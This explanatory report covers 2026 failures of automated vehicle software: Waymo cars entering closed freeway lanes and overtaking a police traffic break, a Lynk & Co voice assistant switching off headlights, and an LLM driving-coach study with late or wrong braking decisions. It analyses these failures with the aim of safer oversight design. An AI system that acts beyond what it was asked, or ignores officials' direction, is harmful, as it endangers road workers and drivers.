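During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stood still at junctions they could have crossed. On freeways in 2026, they instead drove into lanes that road crews had closed, and one tried to pass police who were holding traffic back. In November, California barred them from its freeways.

### Seven months of closed lanes

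Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 and added Miami and Austin in 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Problems began in Phoenix in April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones |
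| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins returning cars to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
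| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides nationally |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls, which it announces the next day |

The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to freeways to July, but according to the filing, it began a week earlier.

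In May, a Waymo carrying passenger Elliot Slade drove through a Bay Area work zone. Slade told CBS San Francisco that the car sped up among the construction signs and flashing lights and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

The June software update did not end the incidents. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, before the three on 9 November. The company says none of them caused a collision or injury.

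California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited Waymo cars repeatedly entering work zones where people and equipment were present. The order took effect on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until the 17th. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo's national pause began on the same day as the order.

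The DMV has set no date for lifting the restriction, but will do so once Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, and its only interim protection was keeping all 4,488 cars in its driverless fleet off freeways.

### Why the cars entered the work zones

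Waymo told NHTSA that the spring incidents happened because its software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs closing the ramps. When a temporary sign closes a ramp that the map shows as open, the software has to follow the sign rather than a map that is correct on almost all other days. These closures were planned, so Waymo could have entered them in the map beforehand.

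The problem of priorities is less obvious. Cones on a fast road can stand tens of metres apart, so a car can pass between them without touching any. The lane behind them is often empty, while traffic in the open lanes is slowing and merging. Software that compares paths mainly by the risk of hitting another vehicle may therefore rate the closed lane as the safest. Waymo has not specified which hazards its cars were avoiding, but this would explain how a system that is good at avoiding collisions could drive towards a road crew. The school-bus error in Austin was similar, because the software followed a sensible rule (keep out of the bus's way) when a more important one applied.

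The June update was meant to improve recognition and rank work zones above other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone, which reduces the harm if the car has entered one by mistake. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

The same update improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a work zone. Officials have not said that the traffic break on Interstate 280 was part of a work zone, so the improvement may not have applied there.

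### A slow patrol car and a raised hand

In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this opens a gap in which crews can remove debris or clear a crash.

If a crew is working two miles ahead of a patrol car that is leading traffic at 20 mph, the traffic will reach them in six minutes. A car that passes the patrol car and accelerates to 65 mph will reach them in under two minutes, when they may still be standing in the lane and not expecting any traffic.

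Rivers reports that on 6 November the Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to get around the patrol before police blocked that route too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

The right response to a patrol car's flashing lights depends on where the car is and how it is moving. A driver should make way for one approaching from behind, and should move over and pass carefully if one is parked on the shoulder. When a patrol car is weaving ahead, the driver must stay behind it. Software therefore has to interpret the patrol car's movement as an instruction, because if it treats the car as just another slow vehicle, overtaking is the normal response.

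Hogan was confused by the first traffic break he met after moving to California, but he slowed down anyway. Human drivers can do this because they assume an officer who behaves strangely has a reason. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a set of rules, and that the social part was always going to be hard for robotaxis. This explanation is persuasive for the traffic break but less so for the work zones, where cones and closure signs have standard meanings.

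To follow hand signals at a junction, the software must identify the person signalling among the other people near the road and distinguish a command from a wave to a friend. It must also determine whether the person has the authority to direct traffic and which vehicle the command is for, since an officer who holds back one lane is often waving another through. It must then prioritise the command over the traffic light, lane markings and map, which the car otherwise follows.

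A car must also keep obeying a command after it loses sight of the person who gave it. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

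The car had recognised the officer and obeyed the command, but its software did not retain the command afterwards. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar fault, because its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. In both cases the software relied too heavily on what the sensors detected at that moment.

One of the two November recalls covers this problem. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

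A car that remembers a stop command until an officer cancels it may wait indefinitely for someone who has gone home, but one that drops the command after a fixed time may repeat the May collision. A reasonable compromise is to hold the command while the car's view of the officer is blocked, and to ask a remote agent only when the view is clear and nobody is directing traffic any more. The agent can then look for evidence that the officer has left, such as a working signal or other traffic moving normally.

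### California's rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, three weeks before the Bay Area incidents. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The rules' emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

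Officials now have four ways to intervene, which differ mainly in speed and in the number of cars they affect.

| Method | What the official can do | Time | Cars affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture or patrol car | Stop, release or redirect traffic | Seconds, if the software understands | Those nearby |
| Telephone line | Have the company hold or move a car | The company must respond within 30 seconds | Usually one |
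| Manual control | Move the car by hand | Depends on reaching the car | One |
| Electronic order | Make the fleet leave or avoid an area | The rules set a two-minute limit | All of the company's cars in the area |

The telephone rule in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* addresses failures like the 53-minute hold during the San Francisco blackout. It requires the company to answer the call, but moving the car may take much longer.

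CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that companies must provide manual override systems that first responders can use. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, companies must also support training for police and firefighters and publish a plan that explains how they should deal with the vehicle and remove it from the road.

The electronic order, which the rules call emergency geofencing, draws a boundary around an area such as the streets near a fire. CCJ reports that the cars must leave the area within two minutes. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as directing the fleet to leave or avoid the area, so the limit more likely applies to the company's instruction than to the last car's departure. The difference matters in heavy traffic. At 25 mph on a clear road, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes and could leave most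 emergency zones, but in a jam like the one during the blackout it might hardly move.

None of the remote methods is fast enough for a car heading towards a road crew. At 65 mph, the car travels about 870 metres in the 30 seconds a company has to respond to a call. Only the officer's signal and the car's own recognition of the closure can work in time, and both failed in November. An electronic order could still keep cars away from closures that last for hours.

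From 1 July 2026, police can penalise violations after they happen. An officer who observes a traffic offence can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company must respond within 72 hours. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, explains that the notice goes to the company, which solves the problem of having no driver to ticket. Koopman doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars means much to a large company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he accepts that counting violations might be enough to motivate one, and says the result matters more than the form of the penalty.

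A count is also useful to the regulator. The 11 November restriction, which changed Waymo's deployment permit, was based on a series of incidents, none of which would have justified it alone.

### Who is allowed to stop a car?

Any means of stopping a robotaxi from outside can also serve a thief, a prankster or a protester. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

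How sure the car must be that a person has authority should depend on the command. Stopping for an impostor usually causes a delay, while ignoring a real officer's signal to stop may cause a crash. If the crash is 99 times as bad as the delay, then under the earlier rule for intervening the car should stop whenever the chance that the person has authority exceeds 1 per cent, which means stopping for almost anybody. When somebody waves the car through a red light, obeying an impostor may cause a crash and ignoring a real officer usually causes a delay, so the car should go only if that chance exceeds 99 per cent.

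This policy protects other road users but makes robotaxis easy to stop. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required neither a uniform nor technical skill. A stopped car is usually only a nuisance, but a passenger threatened by someone in front of the car can't drive away as a human driver could, and has to persuade a remote worker that the person is not an officer. In that situation the delay is more serious, and the car should require more evidence of authority before it remains stopped.

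At the roadside, the evidence that someone has authority to direct traffic is a uniform, a patrol car with its lights on and a plausible place to stand. Clothing alone is weak evidence because anyone can buy a reflective vest. The behaviour of other drivers is harder to fake, since an impostor would have to fool all of them, but it is not conclusive either. In Austin, five human drivers passed the school bus while it was loading.

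Telephone calls and electronic orders allow stronger checks because the company can verify the sender without relying on a camera. It could, for example, call back a dispatch centre on a number it already has, or accept electronic orders only from registered accounts. The 30-second rule still allows these checks, since a company can answer at once and confirm the caller's identity before it moves a car, but the company has to set them up in advance.

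Electronic orders need the strictest checks, because one forged message could clear a whole district of robotaxis or send them all onto the same streets. California lets emergency officials issue these orders and set how long each one lasts. The time limit reduces the damage from an honest mistake, because a forgotten order will lapse. It does not protect against a forger who chooses a long duration, or a real official who uses an emergency power to remove unwelcome traffic. A record of who issued each order, and why, would let somebody review it later.

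Manual control involves the hardest trade-off. A firefighter who has never seen the car before must be able to move it at once, possibly with no phone signal. Any code or key shared with every fire crew will eventually reach someone else, so limiting what the control can do is more practical than trying to keep the code or key secret. A car that moves only at walking pace under manual control, and reports its position while moving, is much less attractive to steal.

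### Waymo's crash record

Waymo defends its cars by comparing their crash record with that of human drivers. Potter reports the company's claims of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury, over miles driven without a human at the wheel. In June 2026, Waymo claimed a 13-fold reduction (equivalent to 92 per cent) in crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

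Waymo made these calculations itself, and the results depend on which human drivers it uses for comparison. A fair comparison uses people who drive on the same kinds of road in the same cities, and adjusts their crash count for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable.

Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. The study is not fully independent because Waymo co-wrote it, but the baseline came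 from Swiss Re's data.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. The analysis shows a trend in Waymo's own rate, so it does not confirm the size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

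The figures make it likely that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they have done most of their driving, but they are much weaker evidence about freeways. The insurance study ended before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Human drivers also have fewer serious crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a robotaxi needs a lower rate there to match them. Even 170 million miles are too few to compare deaths, because American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or only about two over that distance.

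### How both findings can be true

An average crash rate can be low while one situation remains very dangerous, if the cars are rarely in that situation. Take a fleet that drives 10 million miles, over which human drivers would have two serious crashes. With a rate 95 per cent lower, the fleet has an expected 0.1. Now add 100 miles in closed lanes, with a one-in-1,000 chance per mile of hitting a worker. That adds another 0.1 expected crashes, and the fleet's total is still 90 per cent below the human one. But each mile in a closed lane is 5,000 times as dangerous as an average mile with a human driver. (All of these numbers are invented.)

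The people at risk are also different. Passengers benefit from a low average risk, but a road worker in a coned-off area depends on every car staying out of it.

Waymo emphasises that the recent incidents caused no collisions, and Potter quotes its description of them as "largely isolated". The absence of collisions is weak reassurance because there were only 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Even if each had carried an independent 24 per cent risk of a collision, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of none occurring. The true risk is probably much lower, because the cars are good at avoiding people they detect.

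Crash statistics also leave out near misses. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. A car that drives through a work zone without a collision does not trigger this recording, so officials have to rely on the company's other logs and on reports from passengers, workers and police.

The incidents were rare relative to the number of rides. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week, or nearly 2.9 million over the 40 days, which works out to one closed-lane incident for every 260,000 rides. But most rides never come near a freeway work zone. A more informative measure would be how often Waymo's cars entered the closures they encountered, compared with how often human drivers do, since they also sometimes drive into work zones, but Waymo has published neither figure.

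Without that comparison, nobody can show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around closed lanes. The DMV argued instead that the same failure had recurred. Waymo had paused in May, changed its software and returned to the freeways, and its cars then entered closed lanes again. An error that recurs after a supposed fix is good evidence that the company has not understood it, and every car in the fleet runs much the same software.

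The restriction was also narrower than the DMV's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. It applied only to the roads where the failures had occurred, so Waymo kept its service on city streets, where its safety record is strongest. Waymo can continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Human monitors have the weaknesses that the Tempe crash exposed, but an attentive driver can usually see a work zone well in advance.

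## The Lynk & Co headlights, 2026: language-driven assistants that operate the car

On the night of 25 February 2026, a man from Guangxi in southern China was driving a Lynk & Co Z20 along an unlit highway when he asked the car to turn off its reading lights. The voice assistant also turned off the headlights. It did not turn them back on when he asked, and the car hit a guardrail.

The Z20 is an electric SUV from Lynk & Co, a brand owned by the carmaker Geely. The software that left the driver unable to see the road did not steer or brake the car, so no automated driving system was at fault.

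### From reading lights to darkness

The driver said "Lynk, Lynk, turn off all reading lights", according to HK01. He then asked several times for the headlights. The assistant failed to recognise some of these requests, reportedly because he was speaking too fast, and at one point replied that it could not do that yet. The crash injured nobody.

HK01 reported that the crash happened in the early hours of 25 February, but Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, wrote on 26 February that it had happened "last night". Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, notes that stories like this often lack proof, but that this one has a dashcam video and the company's confirmation.

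Published accounts do not give the car's speed. If a request and reply take four seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in that time, so voice control is a slow way to restore headlights even when it works. Some people online blamed the driver for reacting slowly or speaking unclearly. Braking might have helped, but his original request had named the reading lights, and he could not have expected to lose the headlights.

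### How the assistant may have failed

A voice assistant typically converts speech into text, matches the text to a stored command, and sends that command to the part of the car that carries it out. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the Z20's system interpreted "all reading lights" as "all vehicle lights". The speech software may have missed the word "reading", or it may have transcribed the sentence correctly and the matching software then selected the wrong command.

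Lynk & Co called the event a mistaken voice operation but does not appear to have published the assistant's design. The assistant may have used a large language model, but an older program that matches keywords could make the same mistake, so the crash is not evidence about language models in particular.

Internet Info Agency also blames the Z20's centralised electronics, in which shared computers control many functions, for not adequately isolating safety-critical functions from the assistant. This is the outlet's analysis, not an official finding, but the crash supports its main point, because the assistant was able to switch off the headlights of a moving car at night after misunderstanding a sentence.

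### Why better speech recognition is not enough

Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, attributed the crash to the technology's stage of development rather than to poor product quality. He predicted in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) that voice recognition would need another five to ten years or more to mature.

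Even a very accurate assistant would usually be wrong when it interpreted a request on a dark road as "headlights off", because drivers almost never want this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers on dark roads make 10,000 spoken requests about lights, and only one is to turn off the headlights. If the assistant misinterprets one in 1,000 of the others as "headlights off", there will be about ten false commands for every real one. If it made a tenth as many errors, about half of its "headlights off" interpretations would still be wrong.

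A rule that keeps the headlights on while the car is moving avoids this problem without improving recognition. Lynk & Co introduced such a rule within about a day. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reports that on the evening of 26 February, Mu announced an over-the-air update that let drivers turn the headlights off only by hand while the car was moving. A day leaves little time for testing, but the update mostly removed a permission, which is less risky than adding a function.

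Owners quoted in World Journal's *駕駛喊「關閱讀燈」 領克語音系統竟滅大燈* said that the Z20 had no physical headlight switch and that drivers had to control the headlights by hand through a menu on the car's screen. The update prevents the assistant from causing the same accident again, but if they are right, a driver who loses the headlights for another reason may still have to search a menu in the dark.

### The same fault in other cars

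The crash prompted owners of other cars to test their assistants. Most of the results below come from World Journal, and the XPeng entry comes from Internet Info Agency.

| Make | Reported response to a spoken request | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr | A 007 refused "turn off the headlights" but obeyed "turn off all vehicle lights" | Now requires the car to be in Park and an explicit command |
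| Deepal | The assistant replied that the driver must turn the lights off by hand, but they went off anyway | Called it an isolated bug and issued an update |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park before turning off the headlights | None reported |
| Xiaomi | Required the car to be in Park | None reported |
| XPeng | Allowed it only through shortcut commands that the owner had set up | None reported |

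The Zeekr owner ran this test in a stationary car with Drive selected. Zeekr, which belongs to the same group as Lynk & Co, acknowledged that a few vague commands could turn off the exterior lights on some models, and began checking every function that affects driving safety.

These tests do not show that Tesla's and Xiaomi's assistants were safer in every case. Owners reportedly asked them to turn off the headlights, a request the Zeekr's assistant had also refused. A fair comparison would have used the vague request on every car.

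Zeekr's designers had evidently foreseen the danger, but their safeguard depended on the driver's wording, and a different phrase still turned off the headlights. Deepal's fault adds another hazard, because a driver who believed the assistant's reply would not know why the road had gone dark.

### Authority and recovery

The Z20's assistant could control a safety function, and when it made a mistake, the driver tried to correct the mistake through the same assistant. A familiar switch might have let the driver restore the lights within a second or two.

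Repeating a request helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons, and the same is true of asking a second remote agent. If road noise obscures every request, or the assistant has no command for turning the headlights on, a third attempt is no more likely to work than the first. The assistant's reply that it could not do that yet suggests the command was missing. However, InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* gives the reply as "operation could not be completed", which could also describe a failed attempt.

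A physical switch can also fail, but not because the assistant misheard a sentence. The switch must bypass the assistant's software, because it offers little protection if its signal goes through the same faulty program.

Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) links the crash to carmakers replacing buttons with screens and voice control, and reports that industry experts have called for physical backups. China's industry ministry had proposed a standard on physical controls 13 days before the crash. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026) says the draft aimed to let drivers operate critical controls by feel. Its provisions on physical controls would apply to new models from January 2028 and to already approved models from July 2028.

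Two further drafts in October 2026 dealt with voice commands directly. The 10 October draft would stop passengers from operating the headlights, wipers, doors or bonnet by voice, according to *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026). The Straits Times reports that lights and wipers would also have to keep physical controls. The ministry accepted comments until 10 November.

OKDIARIO's *Adiós a las luces con caras y emojis* (2026) reports that the draft lighting standard of 20 October would ban turning exterior lights off by voice command. Carmakers could still let drivers turn them on by voice, but would have to indicate where the manual control is. The ministry is taking comments until 19 December and proposes that the standard take effect in 2028.

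This distinction makes sense because accidentally turning headlights off on a dark road can kill someone, while turning them on unnecessarily wastes a little electricity and may annoy somebody. The ban barely inconveniences drivers, since they rarely need to turn off exterior lights without using their hands.

### How a safety checker works

A rule that keeps the headlights on is a simple example of a safety checker, a design also called the Simplex architecture or runtime assurance. The checker accepts a command from a complex controller only if a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.

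The checker must act before the danger becomes unavoidable. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable states, those from which the backup can still prevent harm, and the checker switches to the backup before the system leaves them.

Take a car at distance *s* from a stop sign, travelling at speed *v*, with a backup that brakes at deceleration *a*. Suppose that the complex controller proposes accelerating at *u*, and that the next check is *T* seconds away. If the brakes respond at once, the checker should accept the proposal only if

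*s* − *vT* − *uT*² / 2 ≥ (*v* + *uT*)² / (2*a*).

The left side is the distance remaining at the next check, and the right side is the distance the car will then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, a proposed acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds, the checker should accept the command only if at least about 14 metres remain. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the minimum rises to about 16 metres. If the brakes and measurements work as assumed, the car will still stop in time whatever mistake the complex controller makes before that point.

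For headlights, the unsafe state is a car moving in the dark with its lights off, and the backup action is to turn them on. The checker needs only a speed reading and a light sensor. It should check the command sent to the lamps rather than the driver's words, so that the same rule applies whether the driver says "all lights" or "headlights".

A checker covers only the dangers that its designers have defined and its sensors can measure. One that checked only for obstacles would have let the Waymo car in Austin pass the school bus, because the lane ahead was clear. A checker also needs a safe action to take, which is simple for headlights but harder for a car on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous. Some equipment, such as traffic signals, does this kind of check in hardware.

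### A language model with a brake pedal

Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, tested a language model as a driving instructor that could warn a student or apply the brakes. They used a real language model but simulated everything else, including the student, who followed a fixed script.

In the main test, the car started 100 metres from a stop sign at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. Every 100 milliseconds, the program sent the model the car's distance from the sign, its speed, its steering position and the direction of the driver's head. The model had to choose between no action, a warning and braking, and add one sentence of advice.

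The researchers gave the model these rules:

- Brake if the car is within 25 metres of the sign and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second.
- Warn the driver if the car is 50 to 60 metres away and its speed is outside the range of 8 to 10 metres per second.
- Warn the driver if the car is more than 99 metres away and its speed is outside the range of 8 to 12 metres per second.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

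A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a rate assumed for this example. The study used 3 metres per second squared for gentle braking and 9 for an emergency. If the car must stop within 25 metres, it can travel 12.5 metres before braking, which gives the model 1.25 seconds to answer. The study also allowed 0.2 seconds for the coach's command to reach the car, which leaves 1.05 seconds.

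The researchers ran three sizes of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, on a powerful workstation. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. The researchers measured each model's response time 300 times and recorded the longest.

| Model size | Longest response | Distance travelled before braking | Deceleration needed to stop at the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
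| 1 billion parameters | 186 ms | 3.9 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 8 billion parameters | 250 ms | 4.5 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 70 billion parameters | 613 ms | 8.1 m | 3.0 m/s² |

(The last two columns are calculations for a car at a steady 10 metres per second, and include the 0.2-second command delay.)

All three models were fast enough for this example, but with gentle braking the largest would have had only about 0.02 seconds to spare. The 25-metre threshold works only at low speed. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 24.1 metres to stop, which leaves 0.06 seconds for the model to answer, too little for any of the three to do so reliably.

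### Fast answers and wrong answers

The smallest model was the fastest but the least safe. It failed to give the right instructions or braking commands, and the simulated car did not stop at the sign. It also drove unsafely in two other tests, one that required slowing for a lower speed limit and one that required changing lanes. The two larger models completed all three tasks.

The largest model stopped the car closer to the sign than the middle one did, with fewer instructions and braking commands. Prahlad and colleagues conclude that larger, more accurate models lead to safer behaviour. The smallest model clearly failed, but the comparison between the other two is weaker because it rests on representative runs with a scripted driver. The largest model also responded more slowly, which may have given it fewer chances to issue commands.

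Fewer braking commands are not necessarily better here either, since the prompt required too many. A driver who slowed evenly from 10 metres per second to a stop over the full 100 metres would still be doing 5 metres per second with 25 metres left. The rule would require the model to brake at that point, even though the driver was on course to stop exactly where they should.

Prahlad and colleagues set each model's deadline at its longest measured response, yet some answers missed it. They attribute this partly to the extra computing work of the full simulation and to the frequency of the requests. But some misses were likely even without these causes. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next response is slower than all 300 earlier ones is 1 in 301, or about one late answer every 30 seconds at ten requests a second. A deadline for a safety function therefore needs a margin above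 the slowest response in a short trial, or a backup that tolerates frequent misses.

As a backup, the study had fixed rules take over when the model missed a deadline. These rules could, for example, trigger emergency braking or make the vehicle pull over. But if every late answer caused an emergency stop, the coach would produce many false activations.

A deadline also doesn't protect against a wrong answer that arrives on time. The program acted on the smallest model's bad decisions because it didn't independently check whether the car could still stop. A check using the formula above would have braked the car about 16 metres from the sign, whatever the model had answered.

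The researchers also made the system deterministic, meaning that the same inputs at the same times always produce the same result. They did this with Lingua Franca, an open-source framework for coordinating programs. Engineers can then replay a failure exactly and test a correction, but a deterministic system can still make unsafe decisions.

Ordinary code could have decided when to brake in this test without a language model, since a few lines could apply the distance and speed rules exactly and almost instantly. A language model might be more useful for explaining a mistake to a student or interpreting an unusual scene, but the study did not measure either ability. A safer coach would use ordinary code to decide when to brake and a language model to explain the student's mistakes.

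### Agents on sale, in simulation and on paper

People use the in-car assistants from Lynk & Co, Zeekr and Deepal on public roads, and carmakers will probably give later assistants more to do. In a report cited by Global Times, the China Society of Automotive Engineers expects a new phase of vehicle cockpits by 2030, in which one main agent acts as the interface and several others work together behind it.

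This arrangement could make permissions harder to control. If the main agent isn't allowed to switch off the headlights but can do it through a lighting agent, the restriction is useless. A check at the headlights would cover every agent, including any the carmaker adds later.

In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) propose a more general system of permissions for software agents and robots. It has five "execution gears" that limit what an agent may do, and a fallback that takes over when certain events occur. They tested it in 10,000 simulated episodes of an assembly task with three robot arms. The system detected 99.6 per cent of anomalies, compared with 2.1 per cent for a single-agent version.

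That difference is less impressive than it looks, because a version that misses almost everything is easy to beat. The researchers also prove that the system prevents collisions, but only under stated assumptions that would fail more often on a public road than in an assembly cell. The work supports the idea of graded permissions but does not show that this system would be safe in a car.

In *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) present a proposal rather than a tested system. They argue that the usual scale of driving automation leaves out a vehicle's agency, meaning its ability to interpret goals, weigh alternatives, and use outside tools and services. Their illustrative scale runs from Level 0, which includes basic cruise control, to Level 4, where a vehicle can form some goals of its own within limits. A Level 2 vehicle could respond to "take me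 to a quiet place", and a Level 4 vehicle could arrange its own repairs.

Yu and colleagues treat agency and driving automation as separate dimensions, so a car with a human driver can still have a capable agent. This is a useful correction because the SAE levels would not have revealed the danger in the Z20. But Yu and colleagues' scale mainly describes what an agent can understand and plan. Assessing safety also requires knowing which parts of the car the agent can operate, because a simple assistant that can turn off the headlights may be more dangerous than a sophisticated one that can only make recommendations.

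They accept that more agency is not always better and that it brings risks to safety, control and accountability. One of their examples compares how a low-agency and a high-agency automated car respond to a passenger's heart attack. They argue that when nobody responds, the car should infer what has happened and get outside help. But passengers fall asleep far more often than they have heart attacks, so an agent that treated every silent passenger as an emergency would cause many false activations. The agent should first sound a loud alarm to wake the passenger, then call for help if there is still no response.

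## Traffic signals run by learning software

Since June 2026, software agents have set the traffic lights at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district. Traffic officers there used to watch for jams at rush hour and adjust the lights by hand, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). A poor timing plan can delay thousands of people, but giving two crossing streets a green light at once could kill people. American signals rely on a separate device to prevent this, and it is not used to choose the timings.

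### What a signal controller does

A signal controller is a small computer in a roadside cabinet. It works in phases. Each phase gives one or more streams of traffic a green light, then a yellow, then usually a brief red in all directions while the junction clears. A full round of phases is a cycle. These definitions come from *Traffic Control Systems* (1989), a standard from the US National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA).

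The simplest controllers give each phase a fixed time. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) reports that traffic agencies still use this method most, mainly because of its cost and reliability. Engineers write separate plans for different hours and days of the week. An actuated controller uses detectors in or above the road. It gives each phase a minimum green, extends the green while vehicles keep arriving, and ends it when a gap in traffic appears or the phase reaches its maximum length.

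More advanced software can change three things:

- **The length of a green.** A busy approach gets more of the cycle, and the others get less.
- **The order of phases.** The software might serve a long queue of left-turning cars early, or skip a phase with nobody waiting.
- **The coordination between junctions.** If two junctions are 300 metres apart, cars at 50 km/h take about 22 seconds to travel between them. Starting the second green 22 seconds after the first lets a group of cars pass both without stopping.

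Researchers often train such software by reinforcement learning. The program tries different signal changes in a traffic simulator, receives a score for results such as shorter queues, and gradually favours the changes that score well.

### The conflict monitor

The conflict monitor sits in the same cabinet as the controller. It measures the voltage at the terminals where the wires to the lamps leave the cabinet, so it can detect a dangerous combination of lights whether the cause is bad software or a faulty switch.

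In NEMA's 1989 design, a technician solders a short wire onto the monitor's card for each pair of movements that may run together. The monitor treats any pair without a wire as a conflict, so a forgotten wire causes needless flashing rather than a crash. Timing software cannot alter the card.

| Fault | Monitor must not trigger | May or may not trigger | Must trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting green, yellow or walk signals | Under 200 ms | 200 to 450 ms | 450 ms or more |
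| No light powered for a movement, such as a missing red | Under 700 ms | 700 to 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms or more |

When the monitor triggers, the whole junction switches to flashing lights. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, recommends flashing red in every direction, which tells all drivers to stop before they proceed. The monitor stays in this state until somebody resets it, even if the power fails and returns. (A junction with no power at all, as in the San Francisco blackout, cannot flash.)

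The delay before triggering limits false activations. A monitor that reacted to every electrical flicker would repeatedly turn busy junctions into all-way stops, each lasting until a technician arrived. In 450 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres, and few drivers could start to respond to a wrong green in that time.

NEMA no longer recommends its 1989 standard for new designs. Current monitors follow a 2016 edition, but some still fit the older cabinets, according to the vendor data sheet *SMART MONITOR MMU2-16LE Series* (Western Systems, 2026).

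A voltage check cannot detect every danger. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021) warns that strong winds or crashes occasionally turn a signal head towards the wrong street. The voltages are still correct, but drivers see a green light meant for traffic on another street.

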